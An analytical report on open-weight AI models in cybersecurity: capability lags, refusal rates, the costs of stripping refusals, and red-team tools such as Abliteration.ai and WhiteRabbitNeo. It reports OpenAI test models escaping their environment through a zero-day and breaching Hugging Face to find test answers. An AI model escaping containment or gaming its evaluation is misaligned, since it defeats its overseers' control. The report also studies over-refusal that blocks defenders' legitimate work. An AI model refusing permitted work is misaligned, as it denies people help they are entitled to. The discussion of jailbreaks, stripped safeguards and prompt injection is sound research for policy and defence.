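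The joint British and American test of K3 makes open models look further behind partly because it compared K3 with the best closed models of the day instead of measuring the lag in time. Those closed models had just made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. When the best models are improving quickly, a model can be much less capable than they are and still be only a few months behind. For cyber tasks, the evidence suggests a lag of four to seven months, with the lower end fitting newly released models and short tasks. The gap has not clearly narrowed since July, but the best open models have become much more dangerous.

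In these comparisons, CAISI also tested the closed American models without their system-level safeguards, and few attackers can get them in that form. If a hosted model's classifiers block an attacker, the only alternatives to an open model are a weaker hosted model or no model, so the best model available to that attacker for exploit work may already be an open one.

### What a simulated network leaves out

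The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network, no security software to block an attack, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders also included a path to the final goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody directs it and gives it initial access.

On a cyber range with no defenders, a failed run costs only money. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, someone who ran it 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one complete success. Against a real company, the first few failures might alert the security staff, who could shut off the intruder's access before the twenty-second attempt. A model that rarely succeeds is therefore much more useful on a range than against a monitored network. A small firm with no security staff may resemble the range fairly closely. One success in ten runs is also a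 rough measurement, consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

ExploitBench has a similar limitation. It runs V8 by itself, without the full browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser. Control of V8 alone doesn't give an attacker control of the computer. The Firefox experiment partly addresses this limitation because it used whole browsers.

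Memorization is harder to rule out. Models train on huge amounts of public code, which may include write-ups of the flaws in a test. According to Pogorelec, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what someone has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization probably inflates the absolute scores more than it distorts the gap between open and closed models.

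The tests may also understate what an attacker could do. AISI did not make a special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it expects its results are slightly low. Anyone with the weights can adjust the tools and instructions around a model for as long as they like, and the score measured by the Japanese institute rose almost fourteenfold after it changed three settings. A skilled person can also step in when a model gets stuck, which the range does not allow.

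None of these tests measures how useful the same models are to defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding bugs. The capability gap may therefore be smaller for some defensive tasks than for long attacks.

### How often open models refuse to attack

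The released models mostly did not refuse to use this ability for attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American test. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, even though Irregular tested the official release. AISI also reports no refusals by K3.1 Pro in its tests.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai intended these safeguards to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, such as bug fixing and authorized testing. The screening and monitoring protect only the version on Z.ai's servers, and according to Axios, the company concedes that it cannot control modified copies. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time.

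The tasks in government capability tests also seldom prompt refusals. The model is told to produce an exploit or attack a practice network, with no mention of a victim. Models refused more often when requests were openly malicious, as in a set of 30 from CAISI. GLM-5.2 still refused most of that set when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

GLM-5.2 refuses firmly when the user admits to a crime and hardly at all otherwise. Skilled attackers don't need to admit to one, because they can ask for the same technical help as a penetration tester would, one piece at a time. Judging by these models, refusals mainly obstruct people who state their purpose, either because they don't know better or because the task makes no sense without it. For example, a request to sabotage a named company's backups is hard to phrase innocently.

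### What stripping costs

Removing refusals can damage other abilities. The damage was small in the models that Arditi and colleagues altered, but those models did consistently worse on a test of truthfulness that includes questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The largest had about 70 billion parameters. People have since removed refusals from far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but the work becomes harder and the results less predictable as models grow. Some stripped copies perform measurably worse than the originals or behave differently in ways unrelated to refusal.

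A simple calculation shows when the damage outweighs the benefit. Suppose the intact model complies with a share c of requests and succeeds at a share q of those it attempts. Its overall success rate is c × q. Suppose the stripped copy always complies, but stripping has cost it a fraction L of its ability. Its success rate is

q × (1 − L)

The stripped copy does better than the original only if L is less than 1 − c, so the more readily the original complied, the less damage it takes to cancel the benefit of stripping.

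| Situation | c | Stripping helps only if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit task with no stated criminal purpose | 1.00 | 0%, so it cannot help |
| One attempt at the lowest rate Anthropic found | 0.64 | 36% of ability |
| Three independent attempts at that rate | 0.95 | 5% of ability |
| Openly malicious request (invented rate) | 0.10 | 90% of ability |

The third row assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the chance that retrying gets past a refusal, because a request that a model has refused once is more likely than average to be refused again. The general pattern does not depend on that assumption. A stripped copy of GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro would probably do no better than the original on exploit work of the kind CAISI and AISI tested, and could do worse. Stripping is worthwhile for openly criminal requests, even if it makes the model much less capable.

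Removing refusals and damaging a model's skill both matter more in long attacks. If a model had a 2% chance of refusing at each of 32 steps, and every refusal ended the run, it would complete all the steps without refusing only about half the time. Removing even such rare refusals would help an attacker who leaves the model to work unattended. But GLM-5.2 went through exchanges of up to 300 messages without refusing, so stripping it could add little. A small loss of skill at each step would also add up, so damage that barely shows on a short quiz could be serious over a long operation.

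Measured results would be better evidence than this arithmetic. CAISI said it had tested no models with their refusals removed, and Irregular tested the official GLM-5.3, not a stripped copy. Anyone with enough computing power could run both versions of GLM-5.3 through the same ExploitBench tasks, with the same settings and number of attempts, and compare the scores. Adding the 30 openly malicious requests would show whether the extra answers were any good, since a model that has stopped refusing may still give a useless reply.

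### Where stripping matters more

The small effect of stripping on exploit work is specific to the open models of 2026. A developer could train an open model to refuse exploit work even when the request gives no sign of a crime. Open models can be trained to refuse strictly: Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is among the firmest in refusing to help with terrorism. If a model were as capable as K3.1 Pro and as strict about exploits as GLM-5.2 is about openly malicious requests, people who wanted exploits would have a strong reason to strip it, and its developer could not count on the refusals lasting.

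Stricter training would therefore make stripping look more harmful without necessarily making the release more harmful. In the calculation above, stricter training lowers c for the intact model but doesn't change the stripped copy's success rate. It holds back only attackers who never find a stripped copy or can't run one.

A model's size limits who can benefit from it. Irregular gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion parameters, far more than the small models that make up much of 10a Labs' catalog. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each number in half the usual space, and confirmed on two general tests that this did not noticeably reduce its performance. Fitting such a large model onto a laptop would take much heavier compression, and CAISI's check does not show that the model would keep its hacking skill.

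Criminals who want the abilities that AISI and CAISI measured therefore need a stripped copy of one of the largest models and rented, shared or stolen computing power to run it. A small stripped model refuses just as rarely, but researchers would have to run these tests on it to know how it scores.

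## Do refusals hold defenders back?

In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models. The agent planted a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. It left more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders used AI to reconstruct the timeline from these records, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

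Hugging Face's team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The records were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, ran it on the company's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

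Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well they could build exploits, and had reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters to measure their full ability. The models used a zero-day to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. In its technical report that August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the unreleased model, a research prototype.

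The attacker therefore faced fewer restrictions than the defenders. The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, similarly wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

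However, the case provides little evidence about refusal-stripped open models, because neither OpenAI's models nor the defenders' model was one. OpenAI had relaxed its own models and ran them on its own servers. According to Hugging Face, the defenders used the ordinary GLM-5.2, as Z.ai released it, and it analyzed the attack without trouble. The incident is more direct evidence for having a capable model on one's own machines than for removing that model's refusals.

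Hugging Face drew roughly that conclusion. It advised defenders to choose and test a local model before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or that get their accounts flagged, during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them. The caveat in the company's disclosure doesn't serve that interest, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

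It is unclear how much the blocked requests hindered Hugging Face. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, says that switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face did not mention a delay in its disclosure. Because its business is hosting open models, Hugging Face could also switch faster than most companies. Rob Lee, a former research chief at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security executives. He warns them that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model they have already tested.

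### Refusals at a defense competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused defenders' requests in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.6%.

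The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused students more often when the students mentioned that they were on the defending team or had permission (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't). The models refused half of the requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission.

When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from those requests and resubmitted them, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak. Ignoring the claims makes some sense, because an attacker can type "I'm authorized" as easily as a defender can, but refusing more often because of them makes much less.

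The 12.2% refusal rate is probably an overestimate. A program counted answers as refusals if they contained certain phrases, including warnings that something "could be misused", which can also appear in helpful answers. In a sample of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5%, but the proportion may differ in the full set, which had a far smaller share of refusals than the sample.

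Not every request was plainly defensive. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team for the competition. The purpose was legitimate, but the tool would work just as well for an intruder. Llama refused, then helped after the researchers reworded the request.

These were also models from 2024, and later hosted models seem to behave differently. The models at the competition refused no requests about analyzing logs, but in 2026 providers blocked Hugging Face's requests for log analysis.

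Stripping all refusals from Llama would have affected at most about 6.6% of these students' requests. A student who switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the ordinary Llama would have avoided about two thirds of the refusals.

### The same models with and without refusals

Refusal counts don't measure the quality of the answers. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared two mid-sized open models of about 30 billion parameters each, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with stripped copies that other people had released. The researchers asked the models to detect flaws in code, classify them and point to the faulty lines. They also asked the Gemma models to write patches. They worded many of the requests in three ways: as neutral code review, as a review with explicit authorization, and in the vocabulary of security professionals.

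Refusals were hardly an issue on the simpler tasks. Both versions of Gemma gave a usable answer about 97% of the time. The stripped Qwen gave usable answers slightly less often than the original when asked to detect or classify a flaw.

Stripping improved Qwen's ability to find the faulty lines. Li and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of the faulty lines that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are correct. A model that names exactly the right lines scores 100%. Qwen's average nearly doubled, from 2.08% to 3.91%, but the model was still almost always wrong. Gemma's average barely changed, from 3.84% to 4.00%.

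The largest difference was in writing patches. Li and colleagues asked both versions of Gemma to patch 59 real flaws in Java programs, using each of the three wordings, for 177 requests per version. They put every answer through a series of checks.

| Check | Intact Gemma | Stripped Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contains a usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch can be applied to the code | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
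| Patched program compiles | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Patch blocks the known attack | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Program also passes its other tests | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

A program compiles if its code follows the rules of the programming language and its parts fit together. A patch can compile and still leave the flaw open, for example by adding a pointless check or guarding the wrong part of the program. It counts as a fix only if it blocks the attack and the program still does its job.

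By that standard, the stripped copy fixed six flaws out of 177 attempts and the original fixed two, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The stripped copy's compiled patches were no better than the original's, with about one in ten being a full fix, compared with one in eight.

The original model's failures to produce usable patches came mostly from how requests were worded. It produced 32 usable patches out of 59 when the request sounded like ordinary code review, 13 when it mentioned authorization, and 8 when it used security terms. Both of the original's full fixes came from the code-review wording, while five of the stripped copy's six came from the other two. Some of the missing patches may have been malformed answers rather than refusals.

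The stripped copy's advantage disappeared with neutral wording. Li and colleagues also tested 71 flaws in Python programs and 65 in C and C++, using only neutral requests. The intact model fixed six of the Python flaws and seven of the C and C++ flaws, while the stripped copy fixed five and four. Including the neutral Java requests, the intact model fixed 15 of 195 flaws and the stripped copy fixed ten, although the final check differed somewhat between languages.

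A defender who describes the job as code review therefore gains nothing from a stripped Gemma, and may lose a little. With requests written in usual security language, the stripped copy produces far more patches than the original, but the defender has to discard nearly all of them. Larger models would presumably fix more flaws, but it is unknown whether stripping would make the same difference to them. Li and colleagues also could not rule out that the released copies differed from the originals in other ways.

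### Requests halfway to an attack

A security team that receives a report of a flaw may want a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real and an attacker could reach it. For a bug in the programming language PHP, the proof of concept might crash PHP, while an exploit would give the attacker control of the server.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten models on this progression. They collected 430 known vulnerabilities and made three separate requests about each: to find and explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept, and to write an exploit. That made 1,290 requests, which they call phases. Three security experts also rated, from one to four, how much work it would take to turn each proof of concept into a real attack.

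Saebo and colleagues treated all 430 analysis requests as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept that the experts had rated one or two. They treated the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits as risky. "Correct compliance" is the share of the 587 safe requests that a model did not refuse. Wrong answers count as compliance, so the measure shows how often a defender would get an answer, whether or not it is useful.

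Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Their correct compliance ranged from 37.6% for Opus 5.5, which refused nearly half of the 430 analysis requests, to 72.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which refused only five. A model that refuses all proof-of-concept requests can't score above 73.3%, because 157 of them count as safe.

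The other two closed models answered some risky requests, but they were poor at separating the dangerous ones from the rest. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 refused 93% of requests for lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of those for higher-risk ones.

The three open models rarely refused. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash refused five, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, refused ten. The models were nearly as useful for building attacks as for defending against them. Among the requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, they succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

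Refusals had different sources in the closed and open models. Among the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from a provider's filter, a deployment safeguard rather than a refusal trained into the model, which either stopped the request or passed it to a weaker model. This doesn't show that the models themselves would have agreed, because a filter often acts before the model can decline. But a defender on a hosted service runs into the filter first, and can avoid it by switching to any open model, whether or not its refusals have been stripped.

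All ten of MiMo's refusals also came from a filter at the company hosting it for the test, so a local copy would have avoided them. That leaves DeepSeek's five as the only refusals by an open model itself in 3,870 requests. Removing refusals from these three models would have made almost no difference to a defender doing this kind of work.

Each model had only one try at each request, so the smaller differences between models may be noise. But the gap between the open models and the five strictest closed ones is far too large to be noise.

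### Who carries the heavier burden?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers can use models that don't refuse while defenders depend on ones that do. Cisco Talos makes the same argument and calls this disadvantage a "safety penalty" that adversaries never face. It adds that attackers mostly don't need to strip refusals from a model, because they can pick one that rarely refuses.

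The competition data can't test this claim, because the students were all defenders. CyberDualEval comes closer to testing it, because it gave the same models both risky and safe requests. The five strictest closed models refused all 703 risky requests and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. As long as both sides use only hosted models, the safeguards obstruct attackers more than defenders.

Whether refusals hold defenders back more than attackers depends on how easily each side can switch to a model that doesn't refuse. An attacker can download an open model without permission and needs only the hardware to run it. A hospital's security team may need a budget, approval and someone who knows how to run the model. Cisco Talos notes that buying suitable processors can take months. The team could instead rent access to an open model from a cloud company that adds no filters of its own, but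 it would have to send its logs outside the hospital, and unfiltered capacity is often scarce.

Defenders also have less time to work around a refusal. An attacker can try again tomorrow, while a responder may have an intruder in the network. Campbell and colleagues point out that refusals are a greater risk for defensive AI agents than for people, because an agent may not rephrase a refused request and could leave a machine unprotected while reporting the job as done. Cisco Talos suggests using software that detects a refusal and sends the request to a smaller, unrestricted model under the defender's control. That guarantees an answer, but the Gemma test produced few working patches, which suggests that a small model's answer may not be very useful.

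Attackers who switch from hosted models to open ones also lose capability, because open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An attacker who wants the newest model has to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that its filters make successful jailbreaks very hard to produce. Anthropic is describing its own product, but CyberDualEval's results for the strictest models also suggest that safeguards hinder attackers, at least those who ask directly.

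Hosted safeguards probably hinder an unprepared defender in an emergency more than they hinder an attacker who chose an open model long ago. But lifting them for everyone would give attackers models several months more advanced than the open ones, as well as sparing defenders the interruptions, so the safeguards don't necessarily help attackers overall. Sacks's argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do as well as closed ones, because refusals there barely hinder attackers.

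### Could better-targeted refusals solve the problem?

If safeguards blocked only what they should, defenders would have less reason to look for a model without them. Anthropic has published a list of what the filters on its Fable 5 model are meant to block, and it classes log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses that the filters should allow. Hugging Face didn't name the providers that refused its requests, but by this standard they should have answered them.

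Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless coding work. A provider in that position has a strong incentive to block too much, because a missed attack can take its product off the market, while blocking a defender usually leads only to complaints.

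More precise filters are possible, though. GPT-6 Astra refused every exploit request in CyberDualEval but let through 425 of 430 analysis requests. In another field, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

Filters for computer security may be harder to narrow. Anthropic places exploit development and penetration testing in a category where legitimate and harmful work differ only in who is doing it and with what authorization. When Saebo and colleagues added a sentence explaining the user's purpose, such as a penetration test for a client, most of the five models they tried changed little. But GPT-5.6 Terra helped with more of the risky requests, and its rate of correct refusal fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Opus 5.5 refused more of the safe requests. Discounting such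 statements makes a model less useful to honest users, but accepting them makes it easy to fool.

A provider can avoid refusing defenders by checking who its customers are, as OpenAI did when it added Hugging Face to its vetted-access program after the breach. But even if the provider's filter had made no mistakes, Hugging Face would have had to send its attacker's data, including live credentials, to another company to use the hosted model. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep a local model even if hosted models stop refusing them.

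Better targeting of refusals could help with open models as well. Intact Gemma did worst when a harmless repair request used security terms, and a developer could train a model to treat such requests like any other code review. If Gemma had done as well with the other two wordings as it did with the neutral one, it would have produced 33 patches that compiled instead of 16. It would also have fixed six flaws, as many as the stripped copy, instead of two, and it could still have refused a request to write ransomware.

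## How do red teams use models that do not refuse?

A red team's ordinary work sounds like an attack, which is seldom true of repairing code. Its members have permission to break in, so they ask for much the same exploits, deceptive emails and malicious files that a criminal would.

After a company installs a patch, a tester may reproduce the vulnerability to see whether the exploit still works. Testers also write payloads, the code an intruder would run once inside, to check whether the company's security software raises an alarm. They send simulated phishing messages, which try to trick employees into giving up passwords, and count how many employees are fooled. They take malware apart to learn what it does and how to detect it. Some also test AI systems, which requires large numbers of hostile inputs. A bank, for example, might test whether a customer could talk its chatbot into revealing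 someone else's account details.

F5 Labs, the research team of the security company F5, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models attract both offensive and defensive teams because the models are good at this work and safeguards on other models can get in its way. It is harder to establish how many teams use open-weight models, or how many use stripped ones. WYSU (2026) reported that developers of open-weight models do not know how people use them. The 10a Labs survey of GitHub implies that about 260 cybersecurity applications use or recommend a stripped model, but it does not show whether professional testers run these tools. Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell the models.

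### WhiteRabbitNeo

Migel Tissera released the first WhiteRabbitNeo model in December 2023. He argued that somebody needed to build an AI for offensive security and that it was best to do it in public. Williams and Tissera later announced that Kindo, a company that sells AI software for security and IT teams, had acquired the project. Tissera told a user on the product-launch site Product Hunt that the model was for authorized testers, so it intentionally had no safety alignment, meaning no training to refuse. The project's developers also trained general open-weight models further on security material, so WhiteRabbitNeo's performance can't be attributed to the lack of refusals alone.

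In SecurityWeek's October 2024 article *WhiteRabbitNeo*, Kindo's Andy Manoske complained that the major hosted models would not let companies ask security questions about their own systems. He compared WhiteRabbitNeo to Metasploit and accepted that adversaries could use it equally well. But he said the model made its exploit code hard to disguise, because "Genuine pentesters don't need obfuscation." A red team checking whether defenders notice a skilled intruder does need disguise, though a tester who only wants to find flaws may not. An attacker could also disguise the code with another program.

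In *Introducing Whiterabbitneo V3*, Vann (2025) wrote that Kindo had worked with "hundreds of thousands of users across 1,400 enterprises". He said earlier versions had sped up red-team exercises and helped novices in hacking contests, but he named no customer and gave no measurements of these benefits. He reported that version 3 solved 5% of the puzzles in Cybench, a test based on such contests. Nine months later, Zhuo and colleagues put the best agents' score on that test at 55%. At 5%, version 3 might have helped a tester with short scripts and explanations, but it could not have carried out much of an intrusion alone.

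Three outside specialists welcomed WhiteRabbitNeo in SecurityWeek's article, but they mostly discussed its potential, and none described using it on a job. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* calls it popular among cybercriminals, but popularity with either group is weak evidence of what they achieved with it.

The model is now called Deep Hat. According to Kindo's *Deep Hat v2*, it has become the company's proprietary model, though the original open project remains available. Kindo still advertises it as uncensored and promises that it runs inside the customer's own environment without sending data out. An ordinary open-weight model can also be run this way.

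### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells access to stripped models. It launched its version of GLM-5.3 on August 31, 2026, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company runs the model itself and, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), does not offer the modified weights for download. Customers therefore get a model that rarely refuses, but they have to send their requests to an outside provider.

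Abliteration.ai's service for uncensored models is intended mainly for red teams, malware analysts and people who test AI agents for banks and other large organizations, according to Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026). A co-founder named Devon argued that defenders have to reproduce what bad actors do to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company also offers to generate examples that other models refuse to write. A developer could use these to train an abuse filter.

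Abliteration.ai's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers can write policies that make the service allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or pass it to a person for review. These policies help an employer control its staff, but they don't protect anyone from the customer who writes them. The company told Gizmodo that its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. It had no robust identity checks when SC Media published its summary. It advertises that it keeps no customer data by default, which reassures a red team with confidential clients but would make it harder to investigate a criminal customer.

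SC Media reports that the AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared stripped models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that TechCrunch found the service would write code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser.

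Wright objected mainly to the timing of a second, cheaper model. Abliteration.ai released it on October 23, days after researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a language used by roughly seven in ten websites. The company recommended the model to "product owners and defenders", but Wright pointed out that attackers would want it too.

Abliteration.ai and its critics probably overstate how much removing refusals matters for exploit work. The company reports that its version of GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the same figure Z.ai reported for the original. In the CyberDualEval tests, the ordinary GLM-5.3 refused nothing, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, on which Abliteration.ai based its cheaper model, refused almost nothing. Customers who want exploits are therefore paying mainly for hosting. Hosting still helps attackers, because few people own hardware that can run GLM-5.3, and a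 service with weak identity checks lets them use the model without it.

### The argument for teaching agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues give the most developed academic case for defenders using offensive AI. They argue that the need for skilled labor once limited tailored attacks, that AI agents remove that limit, and that developers' safeguards cannot restore it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't help much, because a model that reasons well about code can work out an attack that was not in that data. Trained refusals and output filters fail once an attacker controls the weights. They conclude that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders should master the same methods first.

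They propose that researchers build tests covering every stage of an attack, since existing tests leave out stages such as controlling a compromised machine. They also propose that developers stop relying on scripted workflows and train agents through practice on cyber ranges, where a program can check whether an exploit worked. Finally, they propose that organizations keep the resulting agents inside isolated, audited ranges and use the findings to train defensive agents that are safe to release.

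The last proposal means the paper does not support the free release of stripped models, though its title might suggest otherwise. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to grade each offensive agent by measured ability and restrict where it can run. Z.ai did much of what they recommend for training when it let GLM-5.3 practice in controlled environments, but it then published the weights and gave up the control they consider essential.

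Zhuo and colleagues answer two objections to the claim that attacks are inevitable. The first is that criminals might avoid AI agents, which are unpredictable and may set off alarms. The researchers reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first but spread because they were cheap. The second is that AI progress might stall, but they think it would be unwise to plan on that. The models have improved a great deal since February.

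The weakest premise is that defenders will run such agents before attackers do. The paper gives no evidence for this, only reasons why defenders should. Publishing a model does not give defenders a head start, because both sides can download it on the same day. The paper's safety measures would also slow defenders, because each organization would first have to build a faithful replica of its network for the agent to attack.

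Defenders have gotten a head start when a developer gave them access to a hosted model and withheld it from everyone else. For example, Anthropic's trusted defenders had Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

Developers probably can't separate defensive agents from offensive ones, either. The open models in CyberDualEval succeeded almost as often at risky tasks as at safe ones, which suggests that both kinds of task require much the same skill. Anyone who downloaded a defensive agent could also retrain it for attack.

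### Did attackers get there first? HexStrike AI and Villager

People often cite two penetration-testing frameworks from 2025, neither of them a refusal-stripped model, as evidence that attackers adopt such agents quickly. Both connect a language model to existing security tools, so a user can describe a goal and let the model choose the steps.

HexStrike AI appeared on GitHub in the summer of 2025. In early September, the security company Check Point reported that within hours of the tool's release, attackers were discussing it as a way to exploit newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage network traffic. According to Check Point's *Hexstrike-AI*, the attackers claimed that it cut the time to exploit the flaws from days to under ten minutes. The Hacker News (2025) adds that in some posts, attackers pointed out apparently vulnerable Citrix machines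 and offered them to other criminals.

These reports show interest in the tool, but they are weak evidence that anyone used it successfully. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes Check Point's material as screenshots of posts by "alleged" attackers, though its headline states the abuse as fact. People who sell access to hacked machines have an incentive to boast, and investigators cannot tell from a hacked machine alone which tool the intruder used. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* reported more than 1,800 stars on the project's page, but starring a project only bookmarks it, and defenders do that too.

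Villager came from Cyberspike, a Chinese group that describes its work as red teaming. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025), a September 11 report for the AI security company Straiker, warned that criminals might adopt Villager as they had Cobalt Strike. It found that Villager had been downloaded 10,030 times since its release on July 23, and that an earlier Cyberspike product contained AsyncRAT, a remote-control program that attackers commonly use. The AsyncRAT finding is a good reason to doubt the group's intentions, but it doesn't show who used Villager.

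A download count can include researchers, curious programmers and automated systems that copy every new package. During Straiker's investigation, Villager had a little over 200 downloads every three days, about a third of the average rate since release, so much of the total came in an early burst. An upload to VirusTotal, a site where anyone can submit a file for virus scanning, shows only that somebody had the file, but Regalado and Rousseau treat files there as proof that such tools were already in use. They name no victim, and describe their attack scenarios as analysis of what the framework could do. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* nevertheless reported the count as 10,000 downloads by "hackers".

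Villager ran on DeepSeek v3, which Regalado and Rousseau do not describe as stripped of refusals. Its makers apparently considered an ordinary open model permissive enough to automate penetration tests, more than a year before Abliteration.ai began selling its version of a DeepSeek model.

### When do red teams need a stripped model?

How much a red team needs a model that does not refuse depends on how openly harmful its requests have to be. The table combines the results of the refusal tests with a judgment about how testers could word each task.

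| Task | Would an ordinary open model do it? | What stripping adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known vulnerability | Yes, judging by GLM-5.3 | Little or nothing |
| Writing test payloads | Usually, if the request states no criminal purpose | Little, except where one refusal would halt a long unattended run |
| Simulating phishing | Probably, if it looks like an ordinary email | Some, if the tester has to mention the deception |
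| Analyzing malware and attack records | Yes, judging by Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 | Little or nothing |
| Producing hostile inputs for AI systems | Less reliably, since many inputs are harmful on their face | The most |

Stripping refusals is therefore easiest to justify for testing AI systems. Someone checking whether a filter blocks threats or instructions for crimes needs realistic examples, because innocently worded ones wouldn't test it. For exploit work, a team that finds open models too weak would do better with vetted access to a hosted model, if its clients allow their data to be sent to an outside provider.

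A stripped copy also brings a risk that matters more to a professional tester than to a criminal. F5 Labs warns that some model files use a format that can run hidden code when somebody loads them. A red team that downloads a copy from an anonymous uploader could bring malware into a client's network.

Even an official open model can be easy to manipulate. On F5's index of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 46.58 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. F5 sells products that test for such weaknesses. A low score partly reflects the permissiveness that testers want, but a testing agent also reads files from the systems it attacks, and a hidden instruction in one of them could make it act against its user.

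A skilled team can download the developer's original model and modify it in-house instead of using the anonymous file. SC Media found that some security firms saw value in uncensored models for advanced red teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves.

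## What do misuse reports show?

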